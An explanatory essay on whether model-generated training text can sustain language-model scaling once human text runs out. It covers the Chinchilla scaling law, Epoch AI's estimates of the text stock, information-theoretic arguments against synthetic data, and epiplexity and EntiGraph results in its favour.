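# Whether synthetic data can sustain frontier AI scaling after human-written text runs out

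## Scaling, training text and how much of it is left

Synthetic data is training text that a language model writes. For years, developers have improved large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by building bigger ones and training them on more text, which takes more computing power. Developers with enough money can still buy more computing power, but the supply of human writing is limited, and they have long been collecting the public part of it from the web. If models can write useful training text for later models, developers could continue with the same method. Otherwise, they will need another way to improve their models, or progress will slow.

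### How developers train a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A token averages about 0.8 English words, so a 100,000-word novel is about 125,000 tokens. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each token in a huge body of text. A training program compares each prediction with the actual token, then adjusts all the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of these comparisons, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. It learns to do so in post-training, which covers all the training that follows. The developer may train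 the model on chosen examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. Nearly all the human text used in training goes into pretraining, so a shortage would affect that stage first.

Developers track pretraining by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Base models with a lower loss generally do better on other tests too.

### Why more compute calls for more text

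Until 2022 the usual advice was to spend extra compute mainly on making models larger. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and looked for the mix of model size and text that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. They found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model about ten times larger on about ten times as much text.

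They summed up their runs in a formula, now known as the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to their results and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

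The formula can be applied to two real models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher, the earlier of the two, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the fitted constants, its penalty for size is about 0.05 and its penalty for text about 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is higher, at 0.08, but its text penalty is only 0.16, and the total loss drops from 1.99 to 1.94. That small drop made a noticeable difference in practice. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

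The two penalties add, so enlarging the model can make up for missing text only up to a point. Increasing N does not change the text penalty, B/D^b. Because the exponent b is small, halving that penalty takes about twelve times as many tokens.

The constants are less reliable than the general shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and found that the published formula fit it poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues' own estimation methods also diverge at large scale. For a model of one trillion parameters, one method gives 21 trillion tokens and another gives 94 trillion. The broader finding, that text should grow roughly in proportion to model size, has held up better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that later work reproduced it and found it robust to sizable changes in the inputs. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens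 per parameter, Chinchilla's own ratio.

Training compute can be estimated by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP. When a model with N parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes twice that. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, which is 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this rule against an itemised count for models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about 10%.

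Generating text needs only the forward pass, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token, a third of the compute needed to train a model of the same size on that token. This makes synthetic text feasible in principle, but the compute required can grow. A model that rewrites a document must also read it, which takes another 2N FLOP per source token. If a checker rejects nine attempts in ten, each surviving token takes 20N FLOP to generate, more than three times the compute needed to train on it.

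### How much human text there is

The most widely used estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expect with 80% confidence that developers will reach the point of training on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

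Nobody can count the text on the web directly, so Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate it in a paper they have since rewritten. They start with the number of pages in Google's index, which is about 250 billion but could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimate the raw stock at roughly 510 trillion tokens.

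Much of that is spam, boilerplate or duplication. From two web-filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance. They then adjust upwards because developers can train on the same text more than once. Earlier research estimated that repetition could add at most 3 to 15 times the original dataset. Villalobos and colleagues lower the top of that range to 5 because higher values would require an impractical number of passes.

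Because of the second adjustment, the headline figure of about 300 trillion tokens counts the same text more than once. It is a fifth of 510 trillion, counted three times, so the distinct text behind the estimate may be nearer 100 trillion tokens. Quality is also more a judgement than a measurement. Villalobos and colleagues say that no standard measure of it exists, and they define better text as text that produces better models.

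The same researchers also calculate an upper bound on the supply of text from the number of internet users and what they post. They estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024 alone, and that everything ever uploaded comes to about 3,100 trillion. That total includes social media behind logins and other material that search engines do not reach. Training on it would raise serious privacy and legal objections, and it is split among several competing companies. Even if one developer could use all of it, text would run out only about a year and a half later, because demand grows so fast. The datasets of notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024.

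To estimate when demand for training text will match the supply, Villalobos and colleagues combined that historical trend with a projection based on the compute developers are likely to have, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. In the median case, this happens in 2028, when the largest training run would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

Epoch AI has moved its date before. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The date later moved because the researchers changed their view of which text counts; the web had not grown much. They had assumed that good training data was about half books, papers and other curated material, but new experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models tolerate repetition raised it by another two to five times.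 A further change of that kind could move the date again, in either direction. The 2024 figures were still in use in October 2026, when the newsletter essay *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) took them as the measure of the stock of human-written text.

After training on all the available text, developers could still make progress by enlarging their models while keeping the text fixed. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would yield gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off, as the Chinchilla law implies they must. The resulting models would be expensive to run relative to their capabilities.

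### Overtraining

The forecast of 2028 assumes that developers aim for the lowest loss they can reach with their compute. Many now overtrain instead, which means training a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They accept a somewhat higher loss than the same compute could have achieved because a smaller model is cheaper to run, and a company pays for training once but pays for every answer the model gives. According to figures in *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-3, from 2020, had under 2 tokens per parameter and Chinchilla had 20, while Meta's smallest Llama models went from about 143 in the first generation to about 1,875 in the third.

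If a run spends C = 10^27 FLOP entirely on pretraining, the cost rule gives D = √(rC/6), where D is the number of training tokens and r is the number of tokens per parameter. The text needed for the same compute therefore grows with the square root of the chosen r.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens needed | Share of a 300-trillion-token stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 19% |
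| 200 | 913 billion | 183 trillion | 61% |
| 2,000 | 289 billion | 577 trillion | 192% |

With the same compute, one developer would use a fifth of the stock and another would need almost twice what exists. At that compute, training on about 540 tokens per parameter would use the whole stock. Uncertainty about the size of the stock matters nearly as much as the number of tokens per parameter. If the stock is 100 trillion tokens, the run at 200 tokens per parameter needs more than exists. If it is 1,000 trillion, there is enough even for the run at 2,000.

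Training runs seem to have reached about this size. The New York Times put the compute behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. Parekh, who relays the figure, traces it to estimates by Epoch AI. Pretraining may not account for all of that compute. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pretraining, and in reinforcement learning a model trains largely on its own attempts. The table's figures are therefore best read as upper limits on the text Astra needed at each ratio. Because the text needed grows with the square root of compute, each figure would drop by only about 30% if half the total compute went into pretraining.

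It is harder to say how far developers overtrain their largest models. Villalobos and colleagues observe that overtraining tends to be milder near the frontier, where it costs the most. They estimate that Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model was trained at about 10 times the Chinchilla ratio and its 8-billion-parameter model at close to 100 times. They project that overtraining by a factor of 5 would exhaust the stock of text sooner, in 2027, and by a factor of 100, in 2025. Since 2025 has passed, a frontier developer that had overtrained by a factor of 100 would already be short of text.

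### Four kinds of synthetic data

Models can produce enough text to fill the gap. OpenAI's systems were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, which Villalobos and colleagues calculate is about 36.5 trillion words a year. How much another model can learn from such text is uncertain and depends on how the developer generated it.

A rewrite starts from a human document. The generator, the model that writes the synthetic text, might turn an encyclopedia article into questions and answers, or a rambling forum thread into a clear explanation. The facts come from the source, and the generator adds the new form and perhaps some connections the original left unstated.

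Synthetic text written from scratch has no source document. When a developer asks for a textbook chapter on photosynthesis or a story for small children, for example, the content comes only from the request and what the generator learned in training. Mistakes are harder to catch because there is no original to check the text against. Without intervention, a generator also tends to produce similar text repeatedly.

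In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The weaker model can improve a great deal, since the stronger one may have had more text, more compute or better training. This is useful to a company that has a large model and customers who want a cheaper one. It does less to advance the frontier, because somebody has to build the stronger model first.

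The remaining kind of synthetic data is a model's own attempts at a task, filtered by a verifier, meaning anything that can test an answer against a standard outside the model. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, a test suite for software and the rules of the game for chess. The model makes many attempts, the verifier rejects the failures, and the developer trains the model on the rest. The verdicts add information that the model did not supply. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned in a similar way by playing against itself.

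These categories overlap. A large model that rewrites web pages to train a smaller one also distills some of its own knowledge into the text. The distinctions still matter because success with one kind of synthetic data may be weak evidence about another. Villalobos and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024 and found mixed results. Training on generated text had worked best where answers were easy to check, as in mathematics, programming and games. Some studies had found that repeated training on model output made models worse, a decline known as model collapse. The reviewers still considered synthetic data among the most promising ways to overcome the shortage of human-written text.

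Researchers still disagree about how much synthetic data can make up for the shortage of human text. Some think a model can only output what it learned from its training text, so no amount of generated text can replace new human writing. Others reply that a model learns only part of what a text contains by training on it once, and that using computation for rewriting and reasoning makes the same text more useful. Advocates of verifiers and simulated environments argue that checked answers are new data even if no person wrote them. A more conservative group expects repetition, better filtering and more efficient training to make the supply of human text last much longer, with synthetic data playing a minor role.

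## The view that synthetic data cannot add information

Researchers who doubt synthetic data think a model can add nothing to what it learned from human writing except its own mistakes. For example, if nobody has measured the melting point of a new compound and nothing in a model's training text implies it, the model can still write a thousand pages about the compound, but a second model trained on those pages will predict the melting point no better than the first.

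Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called the industry's turn to synthetic data "a big mistake" in an August 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab, base their argument on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind or program within it. They argue that a program that generates data can therefore describe only a small and partly wrong world. Sutton's examples of this complexity are another person's thoughts and the wear in a robot's motors. Javed adds that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to fly by echolocation, a company would first need experts who knew what the right data looked like, so the supply of experts would limit the method.

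Sutton and Javed argue that because the internet is far smaller than the world, relying on it will eventually hold language models back. They would rather build systems that never stop learning from their own experience.

Their examples mostly concern things that nobody has written down. An argument from information theory also applies to the facts that human text does contain.

### The data processing inequality

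The argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a witness reports the result of a fair coin toss correctly nine times in ten, the report carries about 0.53 bits about the toss. If the witness tells a second person who is equally reliable, that person's retelling is right 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. A listener who asked the second person for enough fresh retellings could work out what the witness had said, but would still have only 0.53 bits about the toss.

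The data processing inequality is the general rule: processing a record of something cannot increase the information the record holds about it. Applied to synthetic data, the argument has four premises:

1. The human corpus records part of the world.
2. The developer trains the generator on that corpus and nothing else.
3. The generator writes the synthetic corpus using only its parameters and random numbers.
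4. The developer trains a new model, the student, on the synthetic corpus and nothing else.

Each link then depends on the world only through the link before it, an arrangement that statisticians call a Markov chain. Writing I(A; B) for the mutual information between A and B, it follows that

I(world; student) ≤ I(world; synthetic corpus) ≤ I(world; generator) ≤ I(world; human corpus)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof for a single link. Let X be the world, D the corpus and Z the model. There are two ways to add up what the corpus and the model together reveal about the world:

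I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The bar means "given", so I(X; Z | D) is the information about the world that the model would add for someone who already had the corpus. If the developer built the model from the corpus alone, that term is zero, and I(X; Z) equals I(X; D) minus I(X; D | Z). Mutual information is never negative, so the model contains at most as much information about the world as the corpus does. Random numbers don't change this, because they have no connection to the world. Training the student on both corpora doesn't help either, because together they contain nothing about the world that the human corpus lacks.

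The training objective leads to a similar conclusion when a model trains on its own output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a successor R that learns to predict text from an existing model Q. R's expected loss is the unpredictability of Q's text, which R cannot change, plus a penalty for every difference between R and Q. The penalty reaches zero only when R equals Q, so perfect training produces a copy. If training is imperfect, R will differ from Q, but nothing in the objective makes the difference an improvement. The paper concludes that a model cannot improve itself just by imitating its own output, and that it also needs a way to test proposed changes against something independent, such as an experiment or a proof checker.

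### Ten thousand simulated coin flips

A coin-flipping example shows how synthetic data can appear to add information when it does not. Someone who does not know that a coin is fair flips it 100 times and gets 56 heads, so they estimate the probability of heads, p, as 0.56. The standard error, the typical gap between such an estimate and the truth, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of flips. Here it is about 0.05, so a 95% range runs from about 0.46 to 0.66 and includes the true value of 0.5.

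The person now programs a computer to simulate a coin with a bias of 0.56 and generates 10,000 flips, of which about 5,600 are heads. If the person treats these flips as real data, the standard error is 0.005 and the 95% range shrinks to 0.55 to 0.57. The estimate looks ten times as precise, but it is still wrong by 0.06, and the new range excludes the true value. If many people repeated the exercise, their typical error would be 0.0502, slightly worse than before, because the simulation adds noise. Ten thousand real flips would have reduced the typical error to 0.005.

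Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove a general version using Fisher information, which measures how sharply data can distinguish between nearby values of an unknown quantity. For n flips of a coin with probability p of heads, the Fisher information is n/(p(1 − p)), so 100 flips of a fair coin carry 400 units. The standard error is 1/√400, or 0.05.

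Their theorem states that real data X and synthetic data S together carry exactly as much Fisher information about the unknown quantity θ as X alone. The proof starts from the probability of obtaining both datasets:

p(X, S | θ) = p(X | θ) × p(S | X)

The unknown θ appears only in the first factor. In the coin example, the computer simulates a bias of 0.56 whatever the real coin's bias is, so the simulated flips add no evidence about the real bias. All 10,100 flips together carry 400 units, the same as the 100 real flips alone. By a companion theorem, someone who receives only the synthetic data gets at most 400 units, and possibly none, since a generator could ignore its source data.

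The theorem assumes that the real observations are independent draws from one distribution, and that the synthetic distribution depends only on those observations. It also assumes that the analyst has put any background knowledge into the formula for p(X | θ). Where that is difficult, Dale and colleagues think synthetic data can be a reasonable way to add the knowledge. For example, if an analyst knows that a device recording coin flips fails to record every second head, adding heads to the dataset partly corrects for the fault. Someone training a vision system can add rotated copies of images to teach it that rotating an object does not change what it is. In both cases, a person supplies information that the sample lacked.

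Dale and colleagues limit their claim to statistical inference and explicitly exclude using synthetic data to improve predictive models. Language models are predictive models, so the theorem supports the sceptical view only by analogy. The analogy is still a useful warning about scaling forecasts. If language models behaved like the coin, a developer who counted synthetic tokens as fresh human text in the Chinchilla law would predict gains that did not occur.

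### The span of a model's features

Another argument is that the data a model generates can reflect only the features it computes, meaning the internal quantities from which it builds its predictions. Suppose a model fits points on a graph using only two features, x and x², plus a constant, and the true curve is a parabola with a small ripple. The model can fit the parabola but cannot represent the ripple, so any points it generates lie on a smooth parabola. Training it on a million of those points would only produce the same parabola again.

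Zhang and Du (2025), in *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics*, apply this reasoning to large models. They divide what there is to learn into components, from strong and common patterns to faint and rare ones. A model learns the strong components first, and real progress means advancing the frontier between the components it has learned and those it has not. They argue that a model's own samples stay within the span of its features, meaning everything it can build by combining them. Training on those samples can make a model more fluent or match its confidence more closely to its accuracy, but it cannot widen the span and so "cannot expand capability". The argument does not apply to text from other models. A teacher model with a different design or training history has different features, and Zhang and Du give this as the reason distillation often works.

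The argument assumes that the strength of the components falls off as a power law and that training proceeds smoothly. More seriously, it treats the features as fixed. In the formal version, the span covers the features of every possible input, including any new page of human writing, so the same reasoning would show that human text cannot widen the span either. But models do learn new things from human text, because training changes the features themselves. Zhang and Du have therefore described a model with frozen features, and have not shown that a model which keeps adjusting its features must gain less from its own text than from other text. Researchers have tested a related claim about reinforcement learning by comparing how many attempts models need to solve a problem.

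### Where outside information enters

The data processing inequality is a theorem, so anyone who disputes its application to synthetic data has to dispute that its premises hold. It assumes that each model learns only from the previous link in the chain, which is often false in practice.

Sometimes the generator has seen text that the student has not. Davis Blalock, in the newsletter post *Here's a puzzle* (about 2023), asks how studies could report large gains from generated text if the inequality holds. When GPT-4 writes examples for a weaker model, the gains come from distilling a model with better training data. Gwern, in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025), adds that models from different companies have learned from different private collections, and that users paste in documents no developer has seen. But if all the leading developers had trained on nearly all the available text, their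 models would have little to learn from one another.

Information can also enter when a person or program selects among the outputs. Blalock thinks that filtering explains most of the remaining gains, provided that the generator sometimes produces the desired kind of text and the filter can identify it. This is consistent with the inequality because the filter must supply information of its own. Gwern notes that a person who picks the best of 1,024 outputs adds at most 10 bits, since ten yes-or-no answers can identify any one of them.

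Li and colleagues turn this into a criterion. They call a pipeline closed when everything in it derives from the model's own state and random numbers. Repeated training in a closed pipeline can preserve the model's information about its task or lose some of it, but cannot add any. Let S be an outside signal that affects which outputs the developer keeps or rewards. The limit then becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

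The last term is the information the signal provides about the world, given the corpus. When it is greater than zero, the pipeline is open, and the model can end up with more information than the corpus contained. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, reports a similar condition from earlier research, which is that training on synthetic text can improve a model if the generator contributes enough new information.

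Li and colleagues sort earlier experiments by this criterion. Models trained mainly on their own unfiltered output tended to get worse. Training succeeded when a proof checker or test suite was used to judge the results. It also succeeded when the standard was less exact but fixed, such as a set of written principles or a teacher model that did not change along with the student.

They observed one closed loop directly. They trained a judge model to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and decide whether a response complied, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round, until it rejected nearly everything. Each round's criticisms looked reasonable on their own, so the drift was hard to notice from inside the loop.

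An outside judge does not need to be very reliable. In another test, Li and colleagues had a model score 1,000 responses against lists of requirements, 16 times each. All 16 scorings agreed on every requirement for only 24% of the responses. Training with this judge still produced improvements, which carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the judge's errors being random and largely cancelling out, whereas the drifting judge's errors all went in the same direction.

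An outside signal can also teach the wrong thing. Li and colleagues trained a judge on correct answers from Gemini models and incorrect answers from MiMo models. Gemini's answers were longer and had a distinctive style, and the judge learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving. After the researchers balanced the sources, accuracy began to rise again.

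These cases fit the criterion, but they are a weak test of it, because a researcher can identify some outside influence afterwards in almost any successful pipeline, even if it is only the prompts a person wrote. Li and colleagues describe their framework as mainly qualitative and do not use it to predict how much data a pipeline will need.

Zenil and colleagues show that error can keep shrinking towards zero even as the proportion of real data falls, provided that it does not fall too quickly. In their simplified model, each generation learns from a mixture of the real distribution and the previous generation's output, with enough samples to make chance errors negligible. If the real share falls from a half to a third, then a quarter and so on, only a hundredth of the initial error remains after 99 generations. If the share falls faster, from a quarter to a ninth and then a sixteenth, half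 of the error remains however long the process continues.

Sutton and Javed's account includes the same outside influences. When the podcast's host pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers must have repeatedly corrected those simulators after comparing them with real driving. This supports the point about human labour, and it also means that the simulated data contained information from the real world, so the chain was never closed.

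### What a model leaves unlearned

One of Li and colleagues' successful cases is harder to explain by outside information. Suppose a developer trains a judge and a student on the same corpus and then freezes the judge. The judge's verdicts depend only on the corpus and chance, so they contain nothing about the world that the corpus lacks, and I(X; S | D) is zero. The student may still improve. Li and colleagues also state their limit for a single round of training, with the student's current state in place of the corpus. The extra term can then be positive, because the judge may have learned something from the corpus that the student missed.

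The inequality limits how much a student model could learn, but a student below that limit can still improve without outside information. The inequality would rule out gains from synthetic data only if the model had already learned everything useful in its corpus. Ordinary training leaves some of it unlearned. A second pass over the same text adds no information but usually improves a model, and under the Chinchilla scaling law a larger model learns more from the same text.

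This is partly because information can be present in data without being easy to extract. The number 8,633 completely determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them still takes work. Zenil and colleagues illustrate the point with a row of boxes, one of which contains a marker. If there are 1,024 boxes, the full row holds 10 bits of information about the marker's position. A learner with time to open only half of them gains 5.5 bits on average. With more time, it would gain more from the same row. They therefore treat the inequality as an upper limit that applies equally to every method and cannot show which method will learn most. Gwern similarly argues that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye", because nobody could run the ideal learner it allows for.

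In the coin example, the simulation was useless because the proportion of heads already captures everything that 100 flips can reveal about the coin's bias. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, studied a harder estimation problem in chemistry, where the usual way to gain precision is to run longer simulations of moving molecules, which take a lot of computation. They trained a generative model on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated motion and used it to produce more. With the added data, their estimates were about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of direct simulation. Adding more synthetic data eventually stopped helping, and the remaining error depended on the generative model and its training data.

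This is probably because the standard calculation does not use all the information in a short run, and the generative model supplies a reasonable assumption about how such motion behaves. In this case, synthetic data was worth up to five times the original data before the gains reached the ceiling.

Language models may still be far below such a ceiling, but the inequality gives no way to measure how far. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the conflict between the inequality and the success of synthetic data an apparent paradox and looks for a measure of information that accounts for the learner's limits. There is also some direct evidence that language models fail to learn some of the facts in their training text. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), synthetic text efficiently taught a model specific facts from a corpus, but the model's underlying ability to predict text did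 not improve.

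## The view that computation makes existing text worth more

Some researchers see synthetic data as a way to apply more computation to existing text. In pretraining, a model does a fixed amount of computation on each token, so it cannot do extra work to infer what a passage implies or how it relates to another document. If a generator draws those inferences and writes them out, a model trained on them may learn what it missed in the original text.

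The data processing inequality takes no account of a learner's computing power, so describing these gains requires a different measure of information.

### Epiplexity

Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu, Yiding Jiang and colleagues propose such a measure in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They use "time-bounded entropy" for what a learner can only guess at, such as the random passwords in a configuration file. The patterns it can learn, such as the grammar of ordinary sentences, are "epiplexity", short for "epistemic complexity".

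The dividing line depends on the learner's computing power. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a random seed of, for example, 256 bits into a million bits. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed and then predict the sequence, so in classical information theory the sequence contains only 256 bits of information. If the generator is secure, no program that runs in a reasonable time can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Finzi and colleagues prove that for such a program the sequence has nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

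For the formal definition, let X be a dataset and T a limit on computing time. Many programs can assign a probability to every possible dataset within that limit. The definition selects the program P that makes this sum as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the dataset, given the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy.

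A pattern belongs in the program only if including it shortens the record by more than it lengthens the program. A million fair coin tosses have no pattern, so the best program is tiny and the record takes a million bits. If the sequence alternates between heads and tails, both the program and the record are short. Human text needs both a long program and a long record, because grammar rules and common facts are worth putting in the program, while a writer's unpredictable choices stay in the record.

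Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the loss curve. Suppose a model trains on four million tokens, and its loss averages 9 bits per token over the first million, then 6, 5 and finally 4 over the next three. Encoding each token with the model as it was just before training on that token would take 24 million bits. Encoding the same tokens with the finished model would take 16 million. The difference, 8 million bits or one megabyte, is the estimate of how much the model has learned. On a graph, it is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

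The area is small if the model masters its data at once or never improves, and large if its loss declines steadily over a long period. Finzi and colleagues repeat the measurement with different model sizes and amounts of training to find the lowest total for a given amount of compute. They acknowledge that the area is a heuristic estimate. They also use a more rigorous method, which trains a student model on a teacher's samples and adds up the differences between the two models' predictions. This method is typically 2 to 10 times slower and gives smaller values, but it ranks datasets in much the same way.

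### Two puzzles about rules and knowledge

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and a training algorithm. Both fit in a short program, yet the trained network plays better than any human, and its weights hold megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, so by that standard the network contains very little. Finzi and colleagues argue that the short program can replace the network only for someone who has the computing power to run it, which takes thousands of hours on specialised chips. A player without that computing power can learn things from AlphaZero's games that they could not have learned from the rules alone.

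Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on or off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. An observer with enough computing power can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rule a thousand times. An observer with less has to learn which patterns recur, how fast the moving ones travel and what happens when they collide. That knowledge takes far longer to write down than the rule, so the weaker observer has more to learn. Finzi and colleagues tested this idea on simpler systems, but they have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of the effect.

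In these systems, called elementary cellular automata, a single row of cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models on 100 million tokens to predict the result. Rule 15 produces repetitive patterns, and the loss quickly reached its minimum. Rule 30 produces apparent chaos, and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produces structures that move and interact, and the loss kept falling slowly as training continued. Only the rule 54 data had high epiplexity, although all three datasets came from equally short programs and the same amount of computation.

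In another test with rule 54, some models could work through the intermediate steps instead of predicting the final row directly. Above a certain amount of compute, these models suddenly did better and their measured epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. Structure that is worth learning for one model can therefore be unnecessary for a more powerful one.

In another experiment by Finzi and colleagues, a model learned to do more than the generator it was trained to imitate, which bears on the argument that such a model can at best become a copy of its generator. They generated sequences of 512 symbols from tables that specified how often each of eight symbols followed each of the others, then gave a model part of the table and trained it to predict the sequence. The generator only had to look up probabilities, but the model also had to infer the missing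 ones from the symbols it had already seen. It learned to do both, and epiplexity was higher than when it saw the whole table or none of it. Similarly, a detective novelist can choose the murderer at the start, but a reader who wants to predict the ending has to solve the case.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, but Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. In one test, they trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity, since the model had to infer how the game could have reached it. After further training, that model was better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

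The chess result shows that rearranging the same facts can change what a model learns, but the paper's main experiments do not measure whether rewriting ordinary text has this effect. The theory suggests that a rewrite is unlikely to help if a short, fast program can reverse it, because such a change cannot add much information even for a learner with limited compute. Replacing words with fixed synonyms is one example. Working out an unstated consequence is harder to reverse and has a better chance of helping.

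### Restating facts

Language models can store a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed this in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), using models trained on biographies of invented people. When each person had only one biography, a model could reproduce the text but mostly failed to answer questions about it, even after training on questions about other people. When the training data included several differently worded biographies of each person, the model could answer. The extra versions contained no new facts, but they helped the model connect each fact to the person and not just to the words before it.

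A related problem is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. This happens because next-token training on that sentence only trains the model to produce B after A. A second sentence in the opposite order would train it to produce A after B.

Well-known subjects already have this variety. Textbooks, lecture notes, forum answers and computer code all cover linear algebra, each in a different way. A specialised report may be the only document that contains its facts, so a model is far less likely to learn them. As human text becomes scarce, more of what models have yet to learn will be facts like these.

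### Writing out the links in a small corpus

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to supply the missing variety. They set out to teach Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the contents of 265 articles and short books totaling about 1.3 million tokens. The material was obscure enough that GPT-4, working from memory, correctly answered only about half of a set of multiple-choice questions on it.

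The EntiGraph method has two steps. A generator, GPT-4 Turbo, lists the important people, places and concepts in a document. It then receives the document again with two or three items from the list and describes how they are related. A document with 30 items has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triplets, so the researchers can vary the prompt instead of relying on the generator to produce something different each time. They produced 455 million synthetic tokens, 350 times the size of the original corpus, and trained Llama on them for two epochs, mixing in general text to preserve the model's existing knowledge.

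The test had 4,609 questions with four options each. Unless the table says otherwise, the models answered from memory.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before the extra training | 39.49% |
| GPT-4 | 51.30% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.22% |
| Llama 3 8B with a search tool for the documents | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B with EntiGraph training and the search tool | 62.60% |
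| GPT-4 with the relevant document | 86.09% |

Training on the original documents alone made Llama slightly worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that repeating such a small, narrow corpus harmed the model's general command of English. They also had GPT-4 Turbo rephrase the documents repeatedly, but accuracy rose more slowly than with EntiGraph, and they stopped at 38 million tokens. With EntiGraph, accuracy kept rising up to 455 million tokens, and each doubling added a similar number of points.

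EntiGraph training gave Llama about 80% of the improvement it got from searching the documents, so search is simpler and slightly better for a company that only wants answers about its own files. For scaling, the more relevant result is that a model learned much more from 1.3 million tokens after a generator had used them to write new text.

EntiGraph's advantage over rephrasing probably came from the connections it wrote out rather than from more varied wording. In a later dissertation, *Continually self-improving AI*, Zitong Yang found that about 3.7% of the four-token sequences in the EntiGraph text also appeared in the source document, compared with 3.0% for the rephrased text. Both methods had therefore changed the wording about equally.

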